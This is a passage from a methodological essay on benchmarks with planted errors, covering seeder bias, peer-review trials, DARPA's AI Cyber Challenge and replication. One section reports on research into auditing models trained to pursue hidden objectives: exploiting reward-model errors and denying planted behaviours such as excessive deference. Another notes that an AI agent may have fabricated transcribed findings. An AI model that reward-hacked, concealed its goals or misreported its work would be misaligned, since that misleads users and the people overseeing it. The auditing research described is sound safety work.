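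The effect on other verifiers depends on how much they resemble A. Recall will also fall from 60% to 37.5% for a model that finds the same errors easy and hard as A does, but it will stay at 60% for a model whose successes are unrelated to A's. Screening therefore creates a 22.5-point gap between two models that had equal recall. Models from A's family are likely to resemble it more closely, so screening with A can put the whole family at a disadvantage.

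AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing company, used such screening for its Deception Benchmark, which tests whether models can tell vulnerable code from code that only looks vulnerable. According to Help Net Security's *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test*, AWS generated samples and tried them on leading models. It made samples harder when the models classified them correctly, and excluded those that remained easy. The benchmark has 9,695 scored samples, and AWS tested 12 models on it.

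With simple instructions, the models flagged between 41% and 99% of the safe code. These rates don't apply to ordinary code, because AWS had selected the safe samples for being misleading. The ranking may also be biased against any of the 12 screening models that it includes, and against models that make similar mistakes. Help Net Security doesn't name the screening models. A later model could seem to have improved more than it has, because nobody removed the samples that it found easy.

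Like the filter in FLAWS, this screening may raise the share of wrong labels. AWS guarded against this by having several reviewers check each label without seeing one another's decisions. People later examined 100 scored samples and found no labelling errors, which suggests an error rate below about 3%.

In FinED-Bench, GPT-4o planted the errors and screened them differently, checking whether they suited their context but not discarding those it could find. This could have helped GPT-4o, the top-scoring model, if it rejected errors it didn't understand, since it could then recognize a larger share of those that remained.

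The results only weakly support this idea. GPT-4o found 57% of the reasoning errors, while the runner-up overall, Qwen3-14B, found 23%. But GPT-4o also reported many more suspected errors and is probably a much larger model. Its smaller relative GPT-4o mini found only 8% of the reasoning errors, so being in the same family as the seeder was not enough.

Training on a seeder's errors can link a verifier to that seeder, even when the two models come from different families. He et al. trained Qwen3-14B on additional errors that GPT-4o had planted by the same procedure. Its F1 rose from 43.2% to 53.9%, overtaking GPT-4o's 48.3%. Qwen3-14B may have become better at checking financial documents, or it may have learned what GPT-4o's planted errors look like. Testing it on errors planted by another seeder could help show which happened.

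Builders can avoid much of the bias by screening with a model that is neither a verifier in the test nor closely related to one. If that isn't possible, they can also report scores on a random sample of the unscreened errors. If a verifier ranks much lower on the screened set than on the unscreened sample, the screening probably caused the drop.

### Crossing seeders with verifiers

The clearest way to measure relatedness is a crossed design, in which several models plant errors and every verifier looks for all of them. The results then separate into three parts:

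- **Seeder effect:** some models plant errors that are harder for everyone.
- **Verifier effect:** some models find more errors whoever planted them.
- **Interaction:** a particular verifier does better or worse on a particular seeder's errors than these two effects predict.

The table gives a hypothetical example in which two models, A and B, both plant errors and look for them. The expected recall is the verifier's average plus the seeder's average, minus the overall average. Both verifiers average 60% recall, which is also the overall average. Recall averages 65% on A's errors and 55% on B's.

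| Verifier | Seeder | Observed recall | Expected recall | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 70% | 65% | +5 points |
| A | B | 50% | 55% | −5 points |
| B | A | 60% | 65% | −5 points |
| B | B | 60% | 55% | +5 points |

Each verifier does better than expected on its own errors and worse on the other's. A would lead 70% to 60% on a benchmark with only A's errors, and B would lead 60% to 50% on one with only B's errors. Two companies could each publish a test that its own model wins, even though the models are equally good on average. If shared blind spots mattered more than shared knowledge, the signs in the last column would be reversed. If relatedness had no effect, the interactions would all be close to zero.

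The same calculation can be applied to the two models that planted errors in FLAWS. They averaged 27.2% on their own errors and 28.8% on each other's, a disadvantage of 1.6 points on their own errors, with a 95% margin of roughly 5 points either way. A large effect in either direction is therefore unlikely under the FLAWS procedure, including its filters. Comparing ratios instead of percentage points reverses the sign, giving the models a slight advantage on their own errors.

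An interaction between seeder and verifier is evidence that relatedness matters only if the seeders plant errors under the same conditions. Each seeder should work on the same hosts, with the same instructions and checks, and plant the same mix of error types and positions. Otherwise, a verifier may do well on its own model's errors only because that model planted more of the type it finds easiest. Someone also has to check that the planted errors are wrong, since a verifier that shares the seeder's misconception can get credit for flagging a correct statement. Including two models from each family would show whether an advantage is limited to one model or extends to others in its family.

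Measuring an interaction also takes many planted errors, because the estimate combines four recall figures, each with its own uncertainty. If two models each plant 100 errors, recall is near 60% and the results are independent, the 95% margin of error on the own-error advantage is about 10 percentage points. With 400 errors each, it is about 5 points.

A builder who can't run such a test can leave out each verifier's results on the errors it planted. Xi and colleagues did this when they ranked the FLAWS verifiers, using a statistical model that adjusts for GPT-5's errors being harder. The order matched the raw scores at ten guesses, with GPT-5 first and Gemini last. But Gemini's score now depended only on GPT-5's 265 errors, and its margin of error was about twice as wide as the other verifiers'.

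## What changes when someone other than the method's author plants the errors?

Even without planting unfair errors, a method's author can bias a benchmark in its favour by reviewing only the errors that the method missed. Suppose the developer of a checking tool plants 100 errors in hospital reports, and the tool finds 60. The developer rereads the 40 it missed, decides that 15 were too ambiguous to count, and removes them. Recall rises from 60% to 71% (60 out of 85). The developer may be right about all 15, but the 60 errors that the tool found probably include some ambiguous ones too, which still count because nobody rereads them.

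When an outsider plants the errors and fixes the ground-truth record before the tool runs, the method's author can't change the record to fit the results. If the outsider hasn't seen the tool, they also can't choose error types, positions or wording to suit it. Hiding the errors from the developer prevents them from adjusting the tool to catch those errors.

Having someone other than the developer plant the errors doesn't remove blind spots that the seeder and developer share, whether they are people or AI models. If neither considers that a ward might count transferred patients twice, the tool could score well on the seeder's corpus and still miss this error in real reports.

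### Planted errors in trials of peer review

Medical journals have used planted errors to test their reviewers since the 1990s. In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt and colleagues put 10 major and 13 minor errors into a fictitious manuscript and sent it to 262 reviewers for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The reviewers missed about two-thirds of the major errors, and about 7% recommended publication. The study did not compare training or review conditions, so the choice of errors could not favour one condition, but it could still make the reviewers as a whole look better or worse.

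Fiona Godlee and two colleagues (1998) ran a randomised trial at another general medical journal, the *BMJ*. They added eight weaknesses to a paper that the journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. Some reviewers saw the authors' names and others didn't, and some had to sign their reports. On average, reviewers commented on two of the eight weaknesses. The average ranged from 1.7 to 2.1 across the different conditions, and the differences were not statistically significant.

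The same researchers planted the weaknesses and designed the conditions, but this probably did little harm. Hiding an author's name doesn't make a typical flaw in a study's methods easier or harder to see, so the researchers would have struggled to choose weaknesses that favoured one condition, even deliberately.

The count probably understates how well some reviewers did. One group in the trial did not know it was in a study. A reviewer who seems to have belonged to this group later wrote to Times Higher Education about having listed three fatal flaws, told the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered a fuller review if the editors wanted one. That review would score at most three out of eight, but it would have been enough for an editor to reject the paper.

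The overlap in roles mattered more in a later *BMJ* trial of whether training helps reviewers find errors. Schroter, Black and colleagues (*Effects of training on quality of peer review*, 2004) took three published reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names, changed the titles, and planted nine major and five minor errors in each. They randomly assigned about 600 reviewers to a one-day workshop, a self-taught course or no training. Everyone reviewed the first paper before the training, the second two to three months after it, and the third about six months after that.

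Nick Black created the test papers and helped design the study. Two other designers, Godlee and Richard Smith, helped teach the workshops, and the team based the self-taught course on the workshop materials. The training covered how to appraise randomised trials, and the planted errors were faults in reports of such trials. If the teachers emphasised the kinds of fault that Black had planted, the trained reviewers had an advantage that they wouldn't have on other papers.

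On the second paper, reviewers who had taken the self-taught course found an average of 3.14 of the nine major errors and those who had attended the workshop found 2.96, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. On the third paper, the averages were 3.37, 3.18 and 2.71, and the differences were no longer statistically significant after adjustment. The team concluded that short training has only a slight effect. No outsider planted the errors, so any overlap between the training and the errors would have exaggerated the benefit, which makes the finding of a slight effect more credible.

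Two researchers counted the errors in each review without knowing who had written it or which group the reviewer was in, and their counts agreed closely. Blinding prevents a scorer from giving trained reviewers the benefit of the doubt, but it can't correct for planted errors that happen to match the training.

The reviewers knew the papers were part of a study. Some searched the literature, found the original articles, realised that someone had deliberately corrupted the versions they were reviewing, and looked harder for errors. This could happen in any of the three groups, so it should affect the comparison between them less than it affects overall recall.

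Overall recall was still low. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reported that reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 major errors in the three papers, or 29% to 33% of the nine in each. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed that the randomisation was biased, but fewer than 40% of the others did. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context.

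### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge separated the roles far more thoroughly. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran it from 2023 to 2025 with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. The organisers planted security flaws in widely used open-source programs, and competing teams built AI systems to find and repair them without human help.

Seven teams reached the 2025 final. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scored challenges contained 63 planted flaws, 40 in C programs and 23 in Java. The organisers wrote most of them by hand, basing them on publicly known flaws but changing them so that a model couldn't simply recall the answer. A few were real flaws they had found while preparing the challenges. In some challenges the systems searched a whole program, and in others they checked whether a set of recent changes had introduced a flaw.

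The systems could earn points in four ways:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers the flaw | 1 to 2 |
| A repair that leaves the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on whether a warning about the code is right | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle linking the submissions that concern the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

The first three earned full points if submitted at once and half if submitted at the deadline. Wrong submissions reduced a team's score for the whole challenge, by a negligible amount if 90% of its submissions were right, by 6% if half were, and by 13% if 40% were.

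Requiring an input that triggers the flaw avoids many of the problems with matchers. The organisers can run the program and see whether it fails, so a vague description earns no points. A system can also prove that it has found a natural error missing from the ground-truth record. To test for false alarms, the organisers sent out 13 warnings, five of them wrong, and eight of the challenges contained no planted flaw. One team judged 10 of the 13 warnings correctly, and another nine.

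According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems in the final found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). A flaw counted as found if any of the seven systems found it, so these figures overstate what a single system can do. In the 2024 semifinal, the systems found 22 of 59 planted flaws (37%). Changes in the test may explain part of the increase, because the organisers planted new flaws in different programs and gave the teams much more freedom in how they ran their software.

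The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA (2024) reported one in the database software SQLite3 during the semifinal. For the final, DARPA first reported 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, says that the security firm Ada Logics eventually reproduced and confirmed 27 issues.

Nobody knows how many real flaws the programs contained, so recall can't be calculated from these finds. Mills's formula would estimate about 29 real flaws (25 × 63 / 54), leaving four to find. The true number is probably much higher, because Google's OSS-Fuzz service was already fuzzing many of these programs continuously and had probably exposed most of the easy real flaws.

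### How the organisers' choices affected the results

When an outsider plants the errors, their choices still determine which methods do well. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers, without any AI model, on the programs with planted flaws and found 34 of the 63 flaws: 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow stricter formats. A final with only C programs would have made AI models look much less useful.

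In three of the C programs, the organisers deliberately made most of the flaws easy to find because they wanted to test whether the systems could repair flaws and tell similar ones apart. One of these programs, shadowsocks, contained five flaws that repeated the same mistake in a single function. Using the 86% as a measure of detection therefore means counting flaws that the organisers designed to measure something else.

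Together, the AI systems found 22 planted flaws that the fuzzers missed, and 15 of these were in challenges that showed the systems which code had changed. The systems seem to have helped most when they had a rough location to search, which supports using them to check new code more than to search an old program from scratch.

Some flaws also showed signs of having been planted. Three were back doors labelled with the word "flag", a convention from hacking competitions, and a repair tool only had to delete them. *AIxCC curl details* (2025), by Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, examines how the organisers planted flaws in his software. In one challenge, they added support for a new protocol with the misspelled name "totallyfineprotocl". An attacker might hide a back door in such code, but it doesn't resemble the accidental mistakes that curl's own developers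 make.

The final scores reflected reliability as much as skill at finding flaws. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, ahead of Trail of Bits with 219.4 and Theori with 210.7. Trail of Bits and Theori stopped making much progress partway through, possibly because the network analyser Wireshark needed about a terabyte of disk space once compiled. Theori would have come second without its penalty for wrong submissions. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system using only basic techniques could have finished in the top three if it had run reliably.

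Members of Team Atlanta and of Kudu Dynamics, the company that organised the competition, co-wrote that analysis, and Team Atlanta helped fund it. Their praise for the winner's design therefore deserves some caution. Their finding that fuzzers alone could detect more than half the flaws is more convincing, because it makes the competition and its winner look less impressive.

### Blind audits of AI models

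Researchers have also planted faults in the behaviour of AI models. In these tests, the host is a trained model, and the verifier is an auditor who investigates how it behaves and why. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described an early test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). One team trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, and four other teams investigated it without knowing the objective or how the first team had planted it.

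The objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The first team trained the language model on invented documents that described systematic mistakes in this scoring, then trained it to exploit some of them. The language model learned to seek high scores even when this made its answers worse for users.

Three of the four auditing teams identified the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, while the others could also examine its internal workings and training data. With four teams and one planted objective, the result is closer to a demonstration than to an estimate of recall. Access to the training data may have made the task easier than finding an objective the model had picked up by accident, because the documents used for planting described the mistakes the model had learned to exploit. An accidental objective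 might leave no such description.

Marks and colleagues then tested eight auditing techniques in a follow-up study in which the researchers already knew the objective. Such a study can show that a technique can produce evidence of the objective. But because the researchers know what to look for, it can't show how often an auditor without that knowledge would choose the right question or recognise the evidence.

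*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to compare ways of planting errors. It consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user or opposition to AI regulation. The models don't admit to these behaviours when asked directly. The researchers planted each behaviour in some models by training them on invented documents that described it, and in others by training them on example conversations that demonstrated it.

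An AI agent acting as the auditor succeeded more often with the models trained on documents than with those trained on conversations, so the way a behaviour was planted affected how easily the auditor found it. A benchmark with only document-trained models would make the same auditor look better than one with only conversation-trained models. It isn't clear which training method produces behaviours more like those nobody intended, so a developer can't assume the lower success rate is the realistic one.

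AuditBench separates the roles less fully than the 2025 audit. The agent did not know which behaviour to look for, but the researchers who built it had also built the models. They could have given it tools suited to the behaviours they had planted, even unintentionally. Testing the same agent on models from another group would show whether its success carries over.

### Who knew what, and when

"Blind" can refer to several different people, so the table shows, for each case, who planted the errors, who designed the method or condition under test, and what the people or systems looking for errors knew beforehand.

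| Case | Who planted | Who designed what was tested | What the searchers knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee's trial | The researchers | The same researchers | Four groups knew about the study and one did not |
| Schroter and colleagues' trial | One of the researchers | The same team | The papers were part of a study |
| AI Cyber Challenge | The organisers | Seven competing teams | The rules, the programming languages and the format |
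| Marks and colleagues' audit | One team | Four other teams | Nothing about the objective or the training |
| AuditBench | The benchmark's authors | The same authors | Nothing about the particular behaviour |

Even if the searcher isn't told what the planted errors are, a designer who knows them can prepare the searcher for them, through a training course in Schroter's trial or through the agent's tools in AuditBench. Only in the AI Cyber Challenge and the 2025 audit did different teams plant the errors and search for them.

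When the teams learn the rules also matters. The second version of DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) came out on 6 June 2025. *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's account of its system, dates the scored round to 26 June, so the teams had the final rules 20 days in advance. They had also had three unscored practice rounds with the same kind of challenges.

Practice rounds help teams fix faults unrelated to finding errors, and without them more systems might have failed in the final. They also let teams learn what sort of flaw the organisers tend to plant. Organisers who watch the practice rounds learn what the systems can do, and if they write the remaining flaws afterwards, they may unintentionally make them harder for the strongest system. Writing all the planted errors before the first practice round would prevent this, and using a different seeder for the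 final would limit what teams could learn about its flaws from practice.

### Money, delay and the outsider's own mistakes

Outside planting can be expensive. DARPA offered $29.5 million in prizes over the two years, including $4 million for the winner of the final. Each of the seven finalists also received $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for AI models, or $945,000 in all. They used about $359,000 of this, according to Carney in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. Most of the prize money paid for developing new systems, so a group that only tests existing ones could spend far less.

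Delay is harder to avoid. The organisers spent January to March 2025 testing their own infrastructure, then held practice rounds before the scored final in June. Zhang and colleagues' analysis followed in 2026, and they note that newer models had by then become much better at finding and repairing security flaws. The detection rates from the final therefore describe systems built on models from 2025 and earlier. The *BMJ* training trial left months between papers to test whether the training lasted, and reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67).

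An outsider can also make mistakes that the method's author would have noticed. DARPA first announced that the final had 70 planted flaws, which put recall at 77%. It later corrected the number to 63, which raised recall to 86% although the systems had found no more flaws. In one place, the corrected announcement still gives 68% as the share of identified flaws that teams repaired, but that is the share of all 63 planted flaws. Teams repaired 80% of the 54 they found.

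The organisers also left five challenges unscored because they had no harness, the small program that passes inputs to the code under test. One flaw crashed its program only on the second run. The organisers ran each submitted input 100 times, but some systems ran theirs once, saw no crash and discarded a correct answer. Whether that counts as a failure to find the flaw depends on whether the teams could have known how the organisers would check.

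Repairs are harder to check by running a program. Zhang and colleagues gave the coding agent Claude Code inputs that triggered the planted flaws and asked it for repairs. Fifty-three repairs passed every automatic check, but experts judged 20 of them to be wrong. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did. An outside party that scores repairs therefore needs experts as well as tests. The manual checking for this one agent took a week of a person's time.

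Letting the method's authors challenge the record can correct some of these mistakes, but it brings back the bias from the hospital example if they challenge only the errors their method missed. It is fairer for an independent expert to review every challenged error and a random sample of all the planted errors, both found and missed, without knowing which method found which. The expert's rulings should apply to every method in the comparison.

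Two groups without DARPA's budget can plant errors for each other. Each group freezes its method, then plants errors in hosts that the other hasn't seen. The groups then run both methods on both sets. This crossed design can show whether either group planted errors that suit its own method.

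## What must be published so that others can plant afresh and re-run?

Suppose a research group plants 50 errors in hospital reports and announces that its verifier found 40 of them. Another group can check this claim in three ways:

- **Re-score:** read the verifier's stored findings and decide again which ones match the planted errors. If two of the 40 matches were too generous, recall falls from 80% to 76%.
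- **Re-run:** give the same altered reports to a verifier again, either the original one or a new one.
- **Re-seed:** plant new errors in other reports by the same procedure, and test verifiers on those.

Re-scoring can expose a lenient matcher or a mistake in the arithmetic. Re-running can show that the first result came from a lucky run or from the group's **model stack**, meaning the models, versions, prompts, tools and settings it used to run the verifier. Only re-seeding, which needs the most published material, can show that the verifier did well because those 50 errors happened to suit it.

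| Check | What the first group has to publish |
|---|---|
| Re-score | Every raw output, including failed runs; the ground-truth record; the matcher; the rules for leaving out runs |
| Re-run | The altered hosts and clean twins; the ground-truth record; the matcher; the full model stack |
| Re-seed | Everything needed for a re-run, plus the full seeding procedure with its filters and the candidates they rejected |

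### Re-scoring stored outputs

Re-scoring needs no new model calls, so it costs little and still works after a company has withdrawn a model. Song re-scored ReaLMistake, a collection of AI answers with known mistakes. The outputs of AI error detectors from early 2024 were public, so he could compare pairs of reviews of 900 answers without running any model. He also committed his analysis plan to a version-controlled repository before computing the results, which makes it harder to pick a favourable comparison afterwards.

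A new matcher can change a score as much as a new method does. *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) tested whether two rounds of review work better than one, using the same 30 artifacts as Song's other papers. A single fresh-session review scored an F1 of 37.6%, up from 28.6% in the original experiment. That nine-point rise is larger than the seven-point gap the paper reports between one round and its best two-round method.

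Song attributes the rise to a new matcher, which strips Korean word endings before comparing keywords and accepts near matches. He reports that re-scoring the original reviews with the new matcher gives similar values. But the new sessions also produced 9.3 findings per artifact, up from 4.5, and a matcher doesn't affect how many findings a reviewer makes. Anyone with both sets of reviews and both matchers could score each set with each matcher to separate the effect of the new matcher from that of the new reviews.

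### Song's audit of his own records

In the first version of *Cross-Context Review*, Song stated that fresh-session review ranked first in all three runs. While reusing the data for a later paper, he rechecked the records and found that fresh-session review had ranked first only in run 1, the one run he had tested for significance. By then, *More Rounds, More Noise* had already built on the original claim.

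Song also found a problem with one of the three same-session runs. An AI agent had carried out the reviews and transcribed the results into structured files, and 92% of that run's finding descriptions appeared word for word inside the script that wrote the files. The agent may have pasted in the findings unchanged, or it may have edited or invented them. Song had no raw output to check them against, so he excluded the run.

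He found no significant difference between fresh-session and same-session review, but fresh-session review is significantly better when the excluded run is counted (p = 0.043).

The later audit of all 900 sessions turned up more gaps:

- Song recorded which models he had requested but not which versions the companies actually served.
- No raw output survives for any of the 360 sessions in which Claude reviewed its own work. In several runs, all 30 result files carry the same timestamp.
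- Nobody recorded the prompts that those 360 sessions actually received. The published prompts come from the experiment's main script.
- Song turned the script for one Gemini model into the script for another and did not keep the first version.
- Fourteen sessions with other companies' models crashed, timed out or returned unreadable output, and he had originally scored them as reviews that found nothing.

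Eight of the 14 failures came from one method, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash saw only the artifact. Its F1 is 24.6% if failures count as empty reviews and 27.0% if they are left out. Either rule is defensible, since a user might repeat a failed call, but anyone re-running the test has to know which rule the original group used.

The drop after the first run also looks too large for ordinary noise. Fresh-session review matched 56 of the 150 planted errors in run 1, 37 in run 2 and 29 in run 3. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, the standard deviation of an artifact's F1 between runs was 0.094. If that variation is independent across artifacts, the average F1 over 30 artifacts should vary by about two points between runs, but in the original experiment it fell by 12. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different matchers. Still, something probably affected the whole first run, such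 as the prompt, the software or how the agent recorded the findings.

Song disclosed all of this himself. Outsiders could hardly have found most of it, because the artifacts, records and scripts are available only on request.

### A release that others can check

Mahmud released the chip-design benchmark's data and code, along with all 17,623 responses from the models and judges. The paper prints the full prompts, identifies the exact versions of the two collections the modules came from, and lists every exclusion with its reason.

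Readers can use these files to test their own judgments. For example, a reader who thinks the module that all 12 models rejected is mislabeled can remove it and recalculate. The share of correct modules that the models rejected then falls from 23.8% to 23.1%, so the disputed label has little effect on this rate.

Even with this release, nobody can be sure of re-running the test on the same models. The service Mahmud used returned a model name for 10 of the 12 models, and each matched the name requested. But a company can update a model without renaming it, and the field meant to identify the exact system configuration was empty in every response. Mahmud warns that results may change as companies update their models, and released the responses so that others could still recheck the numbers.

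### What it takes to plant afresh

A published corpus doesn't tell other groups how to make another one. Mahmud's 50 planted bugs, for example, came from an existing benchmark, so testing 12 models on them was a re-run on borrowed errors. To re-seed a benchmark, a group needs:

- the rule for choosing hosts, and the reasons for discarding any
- the error list, with a definition and an example of each type, and the number of each to plant
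- the rule for choosing positions
- the seeder's model and version, its full prompts, tools and settings, and any instructions that its software adds
- the program code and its random seeds, which are the numbers that start a random-number generator and have nothing to do with seeding errors
- every filter in order, with its prompt and threshold
- the candidates that each filter rejected, with the reasons
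- the results of any checks by people

Vague definitions are easy to overlook, because the original team knows what it meant. Song's corpus has an error type coded RCVR, which Song defines in one paper as something a reader could misinterpret. In the other, the main text calls it "recoverability gaps", although the review prompt in the appendix still refers to reader misunderstanding. A group working from the later description might plant code that can't recover from a crash, when the original errors were misleading passages. An example of each type would have prevented the confusion.

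Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott reduce this problem in CRED by numbering the versions of their codebook, so that a second group can state exactly which list of errors it used.

Rejected candidates are worth publishing because a filter's rejection rate can vary widely between models. The filter for easy errors in FLAWS rejected 81% of candidates with GPT-5 but 16% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A group that re-seeds FLAWS with a newer model should compare its rejection rate with these. If its filter rejects only 5%, the new corpus may be easier, and higher recall on it wouldn't mean that verifiers have improved.

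### How much a new corpus adds

A group with a limited budget can run the same test more often, add hosts to it or plant a new corpus. These reduce different parts of the uncertainty. Let C be the number of corpora, D the number of fresh hosts in each and R the number of runs per host. Recall varies between corpora with standard deviation c, between the hosts in a corpus with standard deviation h, and between runs on one host with standard deviation r. If these sources of variation are independent:

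- variance of mean recall = c²/C + h²/(CD) + r²/(CDR)

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Suppose, for illustration, that c is 0.05, h is 0.20 and r is 0.10. For one corpus with 30 hosts and three runs, the three terms are 0.0025, 0.0013 and 0.0001, so the standard error is 0.063, or 6.3 percentage points.

| Corpora | Hosts in each | Runs per host | Total reviews | Standard error |
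|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 3 | 90 | 6.3 points |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 900 | 6.2 points |
| 1 | 150 | 3 | 450 | 5.3 points |
| 5 | 30 | 1 | 150 | 2.9 points |
| 5 | 30 | 3 | 450 | 2.8 points |

Ten times as many runs on one corpus reduce the standard error by only a tenth of a point. Adding hosts helps somewhat, but with a single corpus the standard error can't fall below five points, because the first term stays the same. Five corpora with one run per host give a much better estimate than 30 runs on one corpus, and need only a sixth as many reviews.

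The first term covers whatever all the hosts in a corpus have in common. For example, the seeder may have planted unusually obvious errors throughout that corpus, or a change in its instructions may have shifted the mix of error types. A single corpus is not enough to measure this term. Song has used the same 30 artifacts in at least three papers, so those papers provide estimates of h and r but not of c. In the second paper, the F1 of a single review varied across artifacts with a standard deviation of 0.136, which includes some of the noise between runs.

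Runs can vary even less than in this example. Mahmud had three models judge every module five times, with settings that allow the answers to vary. Each model gave the same verdict all five times on 93% to 94% of the modules, and its overall accuracy had a standard deviation of at most one percentage point across runs, so a sixth run would have added almost nothing.

The formula also applies to the difference between two verifiers tested on the same hosts, if c, h and r describe how much that difference varies. Anything that makes a corpus easier for both verifiers then cancels out, so c will often be smaller, though it still includes placement bias that happens to favour one verifier in one corpus. If the illustrative values applied to this difference, a lead of eight points from one corpus with three runs would be only 1.3 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. With five corpora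 it would be 2.8.

Averaging across corpora removes only the effects that vary between them. If the procedure always puts contradictions on neighbouring pages, all five corpora will favour verifiers that read in short segments. Re-seeding with the same procedure will reproduce that bias, so a group that suspects it would also need to change the rule for placing errors.

### Laboratory packages in software engineering

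Software engineers faced a similar problem in experiments on how people find defects. In *Building Knowledge through Families of Experiments*, Basili, Shull and Lanubile (1999) wrote that too many studies in their field had not been replicated, either by the same researchers or by anyone else. One example was a 1976 study in which Basili and Reiter compared programming teams that followed a disciplined method with teams and individuals who worked as they liked. Basili and colleagues considered the study rigorous, but nobody repeated it, so it remained unknown whether the results would hold for programmers who weren't students, for teams of a different make-up or for another disciplined method.

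They contrasted this with a family of related experiments on reading techniques, which are step-by-step instructions for finding defects in a document. Researchers in such a family keep some conditions fixed, change others on purpose, and record the reasons for each choice so that the next group knows what it is changing. The techniques also became more explicit over time. For example, a second version of perspective-based reading made every step more specific.

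To help others repeat such experiments, Basili and colleagues also drew up guidelines for laboratory packages. A package contains an experiment's materials and methods, and the experience of the people who ran it. For an inspection experiment, that experience might include how long the trainer let participants practise, or which instruction they kept misunderstanding. A team that has run an experiment several times may no longer notice such details.

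Seeded-error benchmarks have similar hidden conditions. The software behind Song's reviewers had built-in instructions, so a group that copied only the published prompts into another program would be running a slightly different test.

How a package is organised matters too. In *Evaluación del Uso de un Paquete de Laboratorio en una Replicación Experimental*, Solari, Apa and Vegas used a structured package in a replication, hoping to show that it was better than the usual unstructured ones. They found it largely complete and easy to use. This is encouraging, but it was only one replication, and other groups may find the package confusing.

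The best way to test a package is to have someone outside the team use it before publication. For a seeded benchmark, an outsider could plant ten errors using only the written procedure. If the builders wouldn't have accepted those ten, the instructions are incomplete.

Carver, Juristo and colleagues define replication in *Replications of software engineering experiments* as the deliberate repetition of a study to check the first results. They add that findings generalise only after others have repeated the work in different contexts and conditions. Faithfully repeating the seeding checks the first results, and planting errors in another field or with a different position rule tests how far they extend. A group that changes the procedure and the field together won't know which change caused a different score.

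### Openness without giving away the answers

Anything published to help other groups check a benchmark can also end up in the training data of later models. Stored outputs are especially revealing because they contain thousands of reviews that correctly explain a planted error. Mahmud's public release includes 22 difficult pairs of modules intended for future models, but those models may have been trained on both the pairs and the explanations.

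Older material carries this risk too. Of the 114 module pairs, 97 come from an older benchmark whose correct solutions may already be in the models' training data. The models scored higher on these than on the newer pairs, but the newer designs are also longer, so the difference doesn't prove that the models had seen the solutions.

One compromise is to publish the seeding procedure but keep the corpora private. Each group then plants its own errors, and no model can have seen them. This makes re-seeding easy but prevents outsiders from re-scoring or re-running the original test. A builder can partly solve this problem by retiring each corpus after use and publishing it in full, with the outputs.

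Rode0day, a bug-finding competition that began in 2018, rotated its corpora this way, issuing new programs with planted bugs about once a month. Bundt and colleagues later used some of these programs in their study of fuzzers. Developers can still tune a tool to the planting procedure if it stays the same.

Publishing the procedure makes it easier to train models for the benchmark, because developers can use it to generate unlimited training material, like the extra errors that raised Qwen3-14B's score on FinED-Bench. Builders can wait to publish part of the procedure, such as a few error types, until they retire the corpus.

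Builders can also publish the altered documents, withhold the labels, and score the findings that verifiers' developers submit. This hides the locations of natural errors better than those of planted ones, because if the host is a public paper, anyone can compare the altered version with the original and see every change. A verifier with web access could do the same during the test. Withheld labels therefore work best with hosts that have never been public.

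When the ground-truth record is secret, outsiders also need some assurance that the builders didn't change it after seeing the results. Builders can publish a cryptographic hash of the record before the test. The hash is a short string of characters computed from the file, and changing a single entry would produce a different string. When the builders later release the record, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the published one.

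### When the original seeder is gone

Even a complete release may not allow exact repetition if an AI model planted the errors. Companies withdraw old models and update others under the same name. The same prompt can also produce different text from one call to the next, and a saved random seed fixes only the random choices in the builder's own program. FLAWS depends on two commercial models for planting and filtering, so other groups will eventually have to substitute newer ones.

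An open-weight seeder avoids part of the problem, because anyone who has saved the model's files can run it years from now, though differences in software and hardware may still change some of the output. Pushkar and colleagues planted flaws with Qwen2.5-32B, and Granger and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b alongside GPT-5. However, an open-weight model may plant cruder errors than the best commercial one.

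A second group shouldn't expect to get the same errors or exactly the same recall. With the illustrative values above, each single-corpus estimate has a standard error of 6.3 points, so the difference between two groups' estimates has a 95% margin of about 17 points. If the first group reports 70% recall and the second gets 58%, the results are compatible. A result of 45% would suggest that the second group's corpus, scoring or verifier differs from the first group's in some important way.

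Before comparing recall, the groups should compare their corpora on the mix of error types, the share of errors that each filter rejected and the share that people judged valid. If these differ widely, the second group hasn't repeated the procedure, and a difference in recall is weak evidence about the verifier.

Changing the seeder may shift all the scores together. In FLAWS, GPT-5's errors were harder than Gemini's for all five verifiers, but the verifiers ranked in the same order on both sets.

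The original team produced both sets and knew what its instructions meant. Another group would have only the written procedure, so its corpus would probably differ more. If that group ranked the verifiers in the same order, with gaps of similar size, that would be a more reasonable sign of agreement than matching the recall figures.
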